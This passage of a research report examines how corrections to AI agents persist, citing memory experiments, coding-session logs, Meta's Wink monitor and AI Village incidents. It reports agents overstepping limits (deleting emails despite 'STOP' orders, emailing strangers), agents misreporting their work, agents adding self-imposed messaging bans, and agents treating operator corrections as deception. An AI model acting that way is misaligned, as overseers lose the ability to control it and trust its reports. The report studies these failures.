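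Retrieved memories did worse than rules for one of two reasons, which the experiment does not separate. Mem0 supplied at most five memories per task and may have missed the right one. Its memories were also worded differently. After the user complained about leftover debug files, the rule gave an order: "Before stopping, remove temporary or debug files introduced during the task." The memory only described the user: "The user prefers cleanup of debug artifacts before finalizing coding tasks." An operator who finds a correction among an agent's notes can easily rewrite it as an order.

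### Checks during execution

Zhou and colleagues' system, TellOnce, had the best result. After a user makes a correction, a model decides whether the user meant it to last, records where it applies and any exceptions, and compares it with the existing rules. It then writes a check and tests it on three to nine invented cases. The check goes live only if it gives the expected answer on every case and a separate model call, which does not see those answers, labels every case to match them. Otherwise, the rule stays in use as plain text if it is clear.

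The checks can run before an action, after the agent produces a file, and before it delivers its reply. If the final reply breaks a rule, the software can send it back for revision. A check that rejects an action works as a hook, so the 70.1% is the result for a patch backed by software. The rules in that condition were also worded more explicitly than the plain-text rules, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the 16-point gain came from the checks.

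In a separate test of 192 instructions, the model was good at deciding which ones should last. It accepted 113 of the 120 that should have persisted, rejected all 48 that applied only to the current task, and held back all 24 that didn't make clear when they should apply. This is encouraging for automatic extraction, which could mistake a lasting correction for a one-off, but the researchers had written each instruction to have a definite answer.

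### New tasks without further corrections

Zhou and colleagues then tested the whole process. Simulated users, each with a fixed set of preferences, corrected the agents during a learning phase. The researchers then froze what each system had stored and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. These conditions are close to those in which an operator expects a patch to work. Some tasks came from ClawArena, in which agents answer questions and do work in a folder whose files change over time. The others were travel-planning tasks from MemoryArena. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the agent violated at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem, another memory system, links its memories in a graph.

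| What carried over | ClawArena: GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Travel: GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.8 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 |
| Mem0 memories | 83.1 | 93.0 | 96.1 | 53.6 | 47.5 | 33.8 |
| PGMem memories | 73.6 | 81.5 | 88.1 | 36.5 | 15.6 | 32.7 |
| TellOnce rules as text | 54.6 | 58.7 | 86.3 | 16.8 | 16.9 | 18.2 |
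| TellOnce rules with checks | 34.7 | 39.2 | 68.8 | 13.6 | 12.6 | 14.5 |

Violations stayed high on ClawArena even with checks, partly because an answer counts as a violation if it breaks even one preference. An operator with only one patch should therefore expect a lower rate.

Most of the improvement came from the text of the rules. For GPT-5.6 Luna on ClawArena, the text alone lowered violations by 45 points, and adding checks lowered them by another 20. On the travel tasks, the reductions were 40 and 3 points. Mem0 had learned from the same simulated users but helped much less, which suggests that turning a correction into a clear instruction and making sure it loads matter more than storing it.

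The same method could also work well on one kind of task and poorly on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 with text rules violated a preference in 18% of travel answers and 86% of ClawArena answers. A patch that works when the operator tests it may therefore fail on a different kind of task.

One model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, wrote the TellOnce rules, ran the checks and scored the final answers. If it misreads a preference, the check and the score can both contain the same error, which would exaggerate the benefit of checking. The experiments also used only three simulated users, and results varied widely between them. For GPT-5.6 Luna on ClawArena, violations with text rules had a standard deviation of 19 points.

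The researchers tested their simulation method against 790 moments from the work of five real AI researchers. The simulator produced an objection at 95% of the moments when the person had objected, and none at 94% of the others. But its objection matched the person's actual preference only 67% of the time, so simulated users of this kind are less realistic about what people complain about than about when they complain.

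### Saved claims that mislead later sessions

A memory that preserves corrections also preserves mistakes. Before the operator banned outside email, the meeting agent might have noted that "the operator likes suppliers to get confirmations by email." The patch that bans outside email would then have to override that note in every new session.

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how such notes arise and what removes their effect. They tested 16 models in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, on 1,600 tasks. In the first session, a scripted user made a questionable or irrelevant claim over five turns. The researchers then erased the conversation but kept the agent's files, and the agent was asked three neutral questions in a new session. In one task, the user insisted that throwing things away is never right and described a method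 for keeping everything. The agent saved this as the user's preferred method. When asked in the new session for a decluttering guide for clients, the agent told them to catalogue every item.

A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four measures, such as whether it sided with the claim and whether it treated the claim as fact. A run failed on a measure if any of its three answers scored 3 or higher. The failure rate, averaged over the four measures, was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim, compared with a baseline of 35.6% when it had not.

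The agents chose what to save, so some of the gap may come from claims and models that were likely to fail anyway. The gap was still 28 points between runs of the same task, and 25 points within the same combination of model and framework. The judge's scores were within one point of human scores for 88% of answers, but a one-point error can turn a pass into a failure, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

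In 38.8% of runs, the agent saved the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a settled preference or a fact. In 25.0% of runs, the note no longer showed that the claim came from the user. A temporary permission such as "You can email this supplier today" could become a standing rule in the same way.

The phrasing of a claim also affected whether agents saved it. OpenClaw agents saved 77% of claims phrased as repeatable procedures and 7% of those phrased as opinions. Hermes-Agent saved 57% and 23%, respectively. An operator who relies on the agent to store a correction should probably phrase it as a procedure, then check that the file contains it. The newest models saved only 10% to 30% of the claims overall. That low rate is appropriate for dubious claims, but the study did not test whether these models save valid corrections more readily.

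### Retracting a claim or editing the note

Mao and colleagues compared ways to undo a saved claim, testing only MiniMax-M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Between the two sessions, the user made one of three corrections over two turns. The figures are failure rates for new sessions on the same subject as the claim.

| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
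| User takes back the claim in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| User tells the agent to treat all notes as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Editing the note reduced failures about twice as much as retracting the claim. The effects look small partly because MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in only about 23% of runs, so most runs had no note to correct. In Hermes-Agent, runs without a note failed 30.0% of the time and the average over all tasks was 35.3%, so runs with a note must have failed about 53% of the time (0.77 × 30 + 0.23 × 53 ≈ 35.3). Editing the note lowered the average to roughly the rate for runs without one.

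It did so even though about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards. The paper doesn't explain this. The agent may have added a qualification beside the claim instead of deleting it, and that may have been enough. Asking an agent to fix its notes therefore doesn't guarantee that the old text is gone. Claude Code keeps its notes as plain text files that an operator can open and edit directly. OpenAI advises against relying on manual edits to Codex's notes, because Codex generates those files itself. For Codex, a rule in AGENTS.md that names and cancels the old practice may be safer.

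Treating all notes as unverified worked best, but it could also make agents less likely to follow a valid patch stored among them. The study measured only reliance on the questionable claims, so it does not show how much useful memory the agents ignored.

Another test gave the instruction earlier, before the agent could save anything. A mild warning had little effect. A strong instruction against saving the claim lowered the share of runs that saved it from 22.8% to 14.2% in Hermes-Agent and from 23.6% to 13.9% in OpenClaw. Failures fell to 29.3% and 29.9%, again about the level of runs without a note. The instruction was itself a prompt-level rule, and agents still saved the claim about three-fifths as often as before. But their notes were less likely to present it as a settled preference, fact or procedure. Operators may be able to get the same effect by requiring every note to record who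 said something and how long it applies, though Mao and colleagues did not test that wording.

### When old and new entries disagree

If nobody removes the old note, the agent's memory contains both versions. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on this problem with 12 simulated users. Each user had a history of about 52 sessions, or 204,000 tokens, in which some facts changed. The histories also included false statements that should not have replaced true ones, and preferences that applied only under certain conditions. The systems then had to answer questions that required choosing the right entry.

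| Memory system | Right entry retrieved after a true update | Correct answer after a true update | Correct answer after a false statement | Correct answer about a condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 78% | 50% | 19% | 16% |
| Memobase | 59% | 41% | 42% | 24% |
| MemOS | 55% | 38% | 44% | 84% |
| Letta | 54% | 40% | 22% | 84% |
| A-Mem | 52% | 36% | 26% | 71% |
| Mem0 | 20% | 12% | 19% | 77% |

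A patch that reverses an earlier practice is a true update, and the best system answered only half of the questions about such patches correctly. LangMem usually had the right entry among the three it retrieved, but it answered correctly in at most 63% of those cases (50/78, calculated from less rounded figures). The retrieved entries may also have included the old one. As in the TellOnce experiment, many of the failures occurred after the model had received the correction.

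LangMem was the best system at accepting updates and tied for the worst at resisting false ones. The operator of the meeting agent needs both abilities, because the email rule should replace the old permission and then stay in place when a colleague says that suppliers are fine to email again. LangMem also did worst on conditions, so it might lose the exception in a rule such as "No outside email, except calendar invitations to suppliers."

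All six systems were less accurate when 20 to 25 sessions separated the conflicting entries than when 5 to 10 did. A patch may therefore be harder to establish against a long-standing habit than against something the agent noted last week. Unrelated conversation in the history also lowered accuracy in every system.

These questions are about invented people, and it is easier to score an answer than to score whether an agent obeys a rule during a long job. All the systems used the same small GPT-5 model. A stronger model might choose better between two entries in its context, but it could not use an entry that the memory system failed to retrieve, and Tao and colleagues found that failed retrieval was the more common cause of error.

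Project files can contain the same conflicts. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily when two instructions contradict each other, and that a project rule doesn't override a user's personal rule. Codex gives priority to the file that comes later. A patch that works in one harness because of its position may therefore fail in another.

Merging a new rule with the old ones should prevent such conflicts, and TellOnce attempts this after every correction. In 16 cases from real correction logs, it chose the right kind of change 15 times, but it also chose the right rule to alter in only 13 of those. Most errors occurred when several existing rules dealt with similar subjects. As the number of stored rules grew from 47 to 497, the share of relevant rules it selected for a task fell from 93% to 80%.

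Claude Code has a command that searches instruction files for contradictions, but by default it does not check the notes the model writes for itself. Those notes remain until the user or the model changes them. An operator who adds the email rule to a project file should therefore search the agent's notes for anything about contacting suppliers and delete it before starting the next session.

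## Logs of real coding sessions

The experiments so far used rules and situations that researchers devised, while logs of real work contain the corrections people typed on the job. Most public logs come from programming, where the developer is usually both the user and the operator. The corrections in these logs are mostly messages in the conversation.

### Faults that developers complained about

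*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories (shared folders of code with their history). About 14,800 sessions came from chat histories that developers had published using SpecStory, an export tool. The rest came from the first release of *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of agent sessions.

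A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and extracted episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. An episode counted only if the developer objected or corrected the agent in the chat. A second pass discarded almost half the episodes because the quoted evidence did not support them, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. The episodes fell into seven categories, and one episode could belong to several.

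| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a stated rule | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread the developer's intent | 27.0% | Added infinite scrolling when asked for pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Called a feature complete just before it failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
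| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed old settings for errors in current code |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed a slide's shape when asked why it was landscape |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | Used syntax that the developer's shell rejected |

Some agents kept breaking a rule after repeated objections, for example by asking for confirmation when the developer had told them not to. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes of faulty behavior per user message fell, but a larger share of them involved broken rules. Other faults declined faster, so the larger share doesn't mean that agents broke rules more often.

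The study attributes nearly three-quarters of the broken-rule episodes to a failure to follow a clearly received instruction, and only 4.3% of all episodes to lost context. These figures may understate lost context, because the model that assigned causes was given only a short description and a few quotations, and could not reliably distinguish an ignored rule from one that compaction had removed. Compaction often removed rules in the SWE-chat sessions that Salle and colleagues examined.

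### What 91.49% measures

Only 1,504 episodes, or 9.33%, ended in a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pointed it out. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%.

These figures are weak evidence that agents seldom notice their own mistakes. The data include an episode only if the developer complained, so they would usually omit mistakes that the agent caught first.

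In the logs, 90.67% of episodes had no clear outcome, partly because developers tend to report failures and say nothing when a fix works. The logs therefore don't show that corrections work 91% of the time. Corrections could have worked in as few as 9% of all episodes or in nearly all of them.

The study is more informative about how much harm the episodes did. In 90.5% of them, the developer lost only time and trust, and just 11 did damage that was hard to reverse. Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that the agents are safe, since developers were often there to catch mistakes early. When an operator leaves an agent running overnight, nobody is there to do that.

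### How often users step in

SWE-chat has more than tripled in size since its first release in April 2026. By September it held almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 repositories. The users had installed Entire, a tool that saves agent sessions alongside the code, and had agreed to publish their logs. They are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Baumann and colleagues call the most common type of user an "expert nitpicker", someone with a stable goal who gives precise corrections.

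In sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. Pushback includes corrections, rejections and reports that something does not work, but also changes of mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead". A model labelled the prompts, and its labels for whether a prompt was pushback matched human labels 79% of the time.

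Tang and colleagues found only about 0.05 breakdowns per turn in command-line sessions, roughly a ninth of the SWE-chat rate. They required evidence of a fault and counted each breakdown once, however many times the developer complained about it. The SWE-chat figure is better read as a measure of how often users steer their agents than of how often the agents misbehave.

Baumann and colleagues don't report how often pushback solved the problem. Most sessions seem to have ended reasonably well, since a model rated 87.5% of them at 50 or more out of 100. In one session rated 10, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections. In another, the user interrupted an agent that was running installation commands instead of editing a file, then repeated the original request word for word.

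Users who gave up are mostly missing, because Entire's logs become public only when the user commits code. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero, the average rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

A correction can also take several messages. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) follows 286 cases from SWE-chat in which a user challenged a claim about the agent's work and the agent admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. Cases where the agent never admitted the error might have taken longer.

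### Whether the same fault returns

Neither large collection includes a count of how often a specific fault returned after a correction. The closest figure is the probability that a session contained an episode of any kind, which was 0.519 if the previous session in the same repository contained one and 0.336 if it did not. Each of the seven forms was also more likely than chance to recur in the next session.

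That is weaker evidence than it seems that corrections wear off. If an agent ignores a rule about tests on Monday and a rule about file names on Tuesday, it has repeated the same type of fault, but this doesn't show that a correction wore off. A difficult project or a developer who complains readily would also produce runs of bad sessions. Individual episodes do show the same fault returning. In one, a developer complained that the agent's changes to a login system had destroyed user data, and soon afterwards found that its latest changes would have deleted the accounts again.

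Two small studies counted recurrences directly and got opposite results. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026), one person recorded 118 agent failures over six weeks in a repository used for job applications, language study and personal administration. After a fix, 39 failures recurred, 8 did not, and the outcome of the other 71 was unknown. Two of the four rule violations recurred.

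The 83% recurrence rate among known outcomes (39 of 47) overstates the problem. A recurrence counted as soon as it happened, while a fix had to hold for seven days to count as a success. Nearly half of the fixes corrected only the affected document, without adding a rule or check, but any later failure of the same kind still counted as a recurrence. Corrections that the user recorded only in chat are missing from the ledger.

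A Microsoft team found the opposite. In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty (2026) turned reviewers' comments into rules in a file that the agent loaded at the start of each session. They tracked nine kinds of error and saw none recur in 74 "session-exposures", a total that counts each of only 11 sessions once for every rule already in force. Only four sessions were mainly about writing new code, so the agent may have had no chance to repeat the error in many of the 74. The agent also worked through a checklist before submitting code, and there was no comparison group without the rules.

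### Automatic corrections at Meta

Meta has tested mid-session patches on a much larger scale. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal coding agent and sends it corrections without waiting for the developer. The system checks for departures from the user's instructions, repetitive loops and repeated misuse of tools. The researchers' detectors found at least one of these problems in 29% of about 43,000 recorded runs.

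Every few steps, a language model reads the run so far while the agent continues working. If it detects a problem, Wink writes a short list of dos and don'ts, which the harness adds to the conversation as a system reminder that the developer can't see. In one example, a user had asked for a particular code-review tool, but the agent began gathering the changes and reading the code itself. The reminder specified the tool and settings to use, and the agent complied.

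Another model judged whether the agent recovered, meaning that it stopped the specific misbehaviour and made clear progress over the next 15 steps.

| Problem detected | Recovered, runs with one message | Recovered, runs with several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from instructions | 87.8% | 78.5% |
| Repetitive loops | 94.3% | 73.8% |
| Misuse of tools | 91.6% | 87.9% |
| All | 90.9% | 79.1% |

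The paper's headline figure, 90%, is the rate for runs with one message. Some of those runs needed only one message because the first one worked, so the rate for all 10,554 runs, 85%, is a fairer summary. The researchers also checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that about one in seven runs it had marked "recovered" had not recovered.

The agent had ignored the correction in 37% of the failures examined. If that sample is typical, agents ignored the correction in about 6% of all runs that received one. Other failures had causes that no wording would fix, such as broken tools.

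A recovery rate doesn't show how much the message contributed, because some agents would have recovered anyway. Nanda and colleagues saw such a recovery when a message arrived late. They therefore ran the detector on two random groups of runs and sent corrections to only one. The detector flagged a problem in 18.61% of checks without corrections and 15.14% with them, a reduction of nearly a fifth. A message cannot prevent the fault that triggers it, so the effect on repeated faults was probably larger.

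In a separate 15-day test, Wink ran on half of the live traffic. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session in that half, and the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. These averages include sessions where Wink sent nothing, so they understate the effect of a message when one was needed.

The comparisons are unusually good evidence that a correction added midway can change an agent's behaviour in real work, but they don't show how long the change lasts. An agent that relapsed on step 16 would still count as recovered. Wink could also send another message if it detected the relapse, whereas an operator who types one correction and leaves could not.

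### Violations that nobody mentions

Studies that depend on complaints miss violations that the developer didn't notice or didn't report. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) avoids this by comparing the instructions in project files with what agents committed. Across 6,541 commits in 268 repositories, average compliance was 59.8% for the 2,053 instructions that a script could check. That is close to the 55% that Zhou and colleagues measured for one user's recurring corrections, although the rules were different.

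Agents followed many of the instructions every time and never followed many others, which the average doesn't show. A rule that has no effect on the first few commits may therefore never work, and the operator can find this out early by checking those commits.

Asking the agent whether it followed the rule is less reliable. Yang and colleagues took one work report from each of 435 randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions and found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In Tang and colleagues' data, at most 18% of sessions contained a misreport that the developer challenged. The two samples differ, but the gap suggests that many false reports go unchallenged. In more than a quarter of the challenged misreports, the agent had also broken a stated rule, sometimes while claiming to have followed it.

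Logs also don't show what would have happened without the correction. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested this by recreating past failures in copies of the repository, with and without the fix. One fix was a written rule to check the newest log entry before quoting a decision. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked it in all three runs with the rule and all three without, so someone reading only a log would have credited the rule with a success it may not have caused. Another rule warned against overestimating how long a task would take. The older Sonnet 4.5 still overestimated in two of three runs, the same as without the rule. Three runs per condition are too few to settle either case, but an operator can repeat the method cheaply. The 30 runs in the main test took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

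### How the logs compare with laboratory results

Wink's 85% recovery rate and the 15.4% of failed programming stages that agents fully repaired in Feng and colleagues' experiment reflect different standards. Wink's judge checked whether the agent had stopped doing one thing and was making progress, while Feng and colleagues required every feature requested so far to work. *Seq@K* (2026), which tests models over repeated rounds of feedback, also found that some revisions ignored the feedback and others addressed it but broke something that had been right. These results suggest that agents usually respond to a correction, but that an operator should check the rest of the work as well as the fault.

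*PRECEPT* (2026) tests whether the effect lasts using a controlled comparison, which the logs lack. Coding agents fixed a security flaw and later received tasks in which they could introduce the same kind of flaw again. In the same session, recurrence on closely related tasks fell by about 20 percentage points and was still lower six tasks later. In a new session, agents introduced the flaw in 26.7% of runs, almost the same as the 27.5% for agents that had never fixed it. With memory features switched on, no agent recorded the fix unprompted. When asked, agents wrote a note in 28 of 36 cases, and the note helped as much as keeping the fix in context. Neither the note nor the retained context helped on less similar tasks involving the same kind of flaw.

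The loss of corrections between sessions would explain part of the persistence that Tang and colleagues found, but compliance can also fall within a session. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), agents followed a rule in a project file less often as they wrote more code, although lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines had no detectable effect. Wink's 15-step window is probably too short to reveal such a decline. Meta could measure it by extending the same comparison to several hours, sending a single correction in half of the affected sessions and counting how often the fault returns.

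## Incidents in which operators corrected a running agent

Meta's comparison followed each correction for only 15 steps. Incident reports can cover months, and they describe operators correcting something the agent actually did. But nobody ran the same agent without the correction for comparison, and much of the evidence comes from the operators or the agents.

### A ban on unsolicited email

The closest real case to the email rule comes from AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives each of its AI agents a computer, an email account and access to a group chat. On 22 December 2025 the operators asked the agents to do as many random acts of kindness as possible, counting only those that the recipient confirmed were welcome. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), published by the Sage team that runs the project, reports that the agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails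 to developers and educators that week. One agent had logged 157 acts by Christmas Day, and another learned to find email addresses that programmers had hidden from their public profiles.

One of those emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, whose furious public response drew attention to the project. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied to his with just "Stop." AI models write the project's goal summaries, which carry a warning about possible inaccuracies, so the counts drawn from them are less certain than the replies.

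The agents had done something similar during two earlier goals. Tekofsky recounts in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, mostly to addresses that did not exist. Most of the emails contained fabricated claims, such as partnerships with charities. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, conceded in a reply to Willison that the operators should probably have changed the prompt then.

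On 26 December, Binksmith told the agents, both in their prompt and in a message, not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each model call contains the operators' text, the agent's own memory and a record of recent events. After about 40 actions, the agent adds selected information to its memory and starts a new session. The message would therefore disappear within hours unless the agent saved it to memory, while the line in the prompt would appear in every session until somebody removed it.

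The agents stopped their email campaigns at once, but they began preparing contributions to open-source projects, which would also have gone to strangers. Binksmith extended the rule 37 minutes after first giving it, to cover comments and proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agents stopped again. They wrote a guide to offering kindness only when asked, built a website where people could request help, and asked Binksmith to approve it. Binksmith did not answer that day, and the agents did not launch the site. Binksmith reported that they were "taking it on board" so far.

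That report covers only the first hours of the patch. The goal also ended the same day, which removed the agents' main reason for writing to strangers. The formula's f therefore probably fell just after the patch arrived, so even an empty outbox in January would be weak evidence of compliance.

### What happened to the rule in 2026

Later goals gave the agents new reasons to contact people. In February they recruited volunteers to clean parks in New York and San Francisco. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* describes confirmation emails to people who had signed up, which the rule allowed. It also describes a reply from San Francisco's parks department. Somebody must have contacted the department first, though the goal could hardly have been met otherwise.

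In March the operators asked the agents to meet AI agents outside the project. Within half an hour the agents had reported opening more than 20 messages on other projects' GitHub pages, according to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026), although some of these messages turned out not to exist. Binksmith's December rule had covered GitHub comments, but the new goal invited contact with those projects' agents, so it is hard to call this a violation.

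The agents' outreach spread most clearly to a new channel in April, when they were raising money for Doctors Without Borders. Accounts called Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (bot) posted about the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people. Binksmith then restated the ban and widened it to include "posting to websites that haven't expressed their interest in you posting there", as quoted by one of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro, in *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*. The agent wrote that it had cancelled its outreach on another site and that the forum was now off-limits. It still cited the rule in a later post, *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*.

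So the ban began with email and grew to include GitHub and then websites, each time after the agents had started using or preparing to use the new channel. This is the failure described at the start, in which an agent obeys a patch in the case that prompted it but not in similar ones. A rule against contacting strangers by any route might have prevented two rounds of correction, but it would have needed exceptions for the park department and the outside agents.

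On 14 April, the operators added a tool for agents to request approval for unsolicited outreach. The agent specifies the recipient and the text, and the operators approve messages that offer the recipient substantial value. Replies and contact with outside AI agents need no approval. Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated how much people would value hearing from them, or ignored the question. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a bug lost all of the first day's requests, and approvals were slow even after a fix.

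The tool addresses Willison's main objection, that the agents wrote to strangers without human review. But it doesn't intercept messages. The agents still have Gmail accounts, and only the prompt requires them to use the tool first and respect a refusal. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 5*, a profile of an agent that joined later, describes an ambiguous case. The operators denied that agent's request to contact a directory, and a second agent submitted a proposed addition to a public list on its behalf. This may have been a way around the approval rule or just around a technical problem.

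None of these summaries reports another wave of complaints about email. That is weak evidence that the patch held, partly because filters quarantined many of the agents' emails in February and blocked a submission to a government agency in March. Such filtering could reduce complaints even if the agents sent just as many emails. Google's *Set up email quarantine* explains that an organisation using its business email can hold outgoing messages for review before delivery. Nothing the project has published shows whether its own staff, Google or the recipients' systems delayed the agents' emails.

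Nobody appears to have measured how long the rule lasted. Researchers could start by counting the agents' emails to people who had never written to them, before and after 26 December, with separate counts for goals that called for outreach and goals that did not. The project makes its transcripts available to researchers and, according to AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers*, offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying them. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* shows that Claude Opus 4.5, the agent that wrote to Pike, was still running on 4 December 2026, so its record covers almost a year.

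In a 2026 post, the AI Village team reported that agents running GPT-5.6 models had also begun to restrict their outreach more tightly than their prompts required. One filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, even though its goal was outreach to other AI agents. The team doesn't trace these rules to the December patch, but each agent in the Village periodically rewrites its notes, which could produce that result. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes an agent that had noted some discussion threads to avoid because the agents in them were talking in circles. When the agent compressed its memory, the note became a stronger and stranger warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

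### When the old behaviour returns

In a review of the project's first nine months, Tekofsky concludes that agents developed habits that "overrode explicit instructions over time". OpenAI's agents abandoned several assigned tasks to work on spreadsheets or infrastructure. Claude agents exaggerated what they had achieved, and Gemini agents assumed that working systems were broken.

These examples mostly involve neglected goals rather than broken prohibitions, so they don't show that the email ban would fade. Each model also had only one running copy with one accumulated memory, so a habit may come from the model or from something that copy once wrote down. Tekofsky describes the project as a source of existence proofs, not measurements.

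One habit returned after the operators corrected it. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro published a plea for help from a "trapped AI", after mistaking its own misplaced clicks for faults in its computer. The operators repaired the computer and talked the agent through the problem, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*. In 2026 the agent wrote that a hostile adversary controlled its system. The operators asked the other agents to help, and on 22 June they got it to run network tests whose results contradicted the belief. It withdrew the claim that afternoon, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026).

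The first correction was made in conversation, and the only obvious way for it to reach later sessions was through the agent's memory, where reports of faulty software had also been accumulating. Nobody has published an analysis of whether the correction was still in the agent's notes when the belief returned. Real technical problems could also have revived the belief.

Agents can even remember a correction as evidence against the operator. Kozobarich, who observed the project from outside, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that agents usually accepted what humans told them. But in one case the agents had spent a day searching for a document that did not exist, and when the operators told them so, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them. One agent later wrote a history that described this as the moment when the agents "chose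 to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". In another case, the agents had voted one agent out of a game after a technical failure. An administrator explained the failure the next day, but the agents let the vote stand, and one of them recorded the explanation in its memory as a false excuse.

Both corrections were about facts. An instruction about conduct is harder for the agent to dispute, since the operator has the authority to ban email regardless of what the agent believes happened. But a patch often includes a factual reason, such as "Suppliers have complained about your emails." If the agent's notes describe those suppliers as grateful, the operator should correct the notes too.

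### Rules that agents turned into scripts

On 25 May 2026, the operators gave the Village agents a day to improve their memories, but the agents could not change the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 examined why it had twice sent duplicate feedback even though its memory contained a rule to check for its own earlier messages. It had not checked, and it concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), this became the day's guiding idea.

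GPT-5.5 wrote a script that blocks duplicate chat messages by requiring a four-field note before sending. Claude Opus 4.7 put seven short commands in one file to read every session and moved the stories behind them to another to open when needed. Zhou and colleagues' experiment supports a similar approach.

A script the agent has to start is weaker than a hook, because the agent can forget to run it just as it forgot the rule. Still, a fixed step such as "Run this before every message" may be easier to follow than a general warning. The exercise lasted a day and included no count of duplicate messages before and after, so it is better evidence of what the agents thought had gone wrong than of whether the remedy worked. The agents also spent much of the day building memory systems they would have to keep using.

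### Discounts at an office shop

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. Customers persuaded it to hand out discount codes and free goods, and the shop lost money. In Anthropic's account, *Project Vend* (2025), an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when almost every customer worked for Anthropic. The agent agreed and, after further discussion, announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

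The report is accurate, but the correction came from one of the shop's customers, who argued with the agent in chat, rather than from an operator. The agent then announced the new rule itself, and Anthropic does not describe anyone adding it to the system prompt. The agent had a tool for keeping notes because the shop's history was too long for its context window, but it is unclear whether it noted the new policy. The announcement may have left the context before the discounts resumed, or the agent may have resumed them while the announcement was still there. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too ready to grant requests for discounts, which would favour the second explanation.

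Anthropic made many changes in the second phase, which it described in December 2025, including newer models, better records of what the agent's stock had cost, and a second agent as a manager. Discounts fell by about 80% after Anthropic added the manager, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic gave more credit to procedures than to the manager, such as making the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer.

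Those procedures were also partly prompt text, so the second phase doesn't show that prompting had failed and software had to replace it. The original promise was to stop doing something, while the procedure gave the agent a task to complete before each sale, much like the checklists in the Village. But new models, tools and staff arrived at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from any one change.

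### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue had been using OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, to sort a small test inbox. It worked well, so in February 2026 Yue gave it a real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue blamed compaction, saying that the real inbox was so large that it triggered a summary of the agent's context, and that the summary omitted the instruction. A later inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues showed that this can happen.

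Yue tried to correct the agent from a phone. The screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Between these messages, the agent kept issuing commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's incident database entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*.

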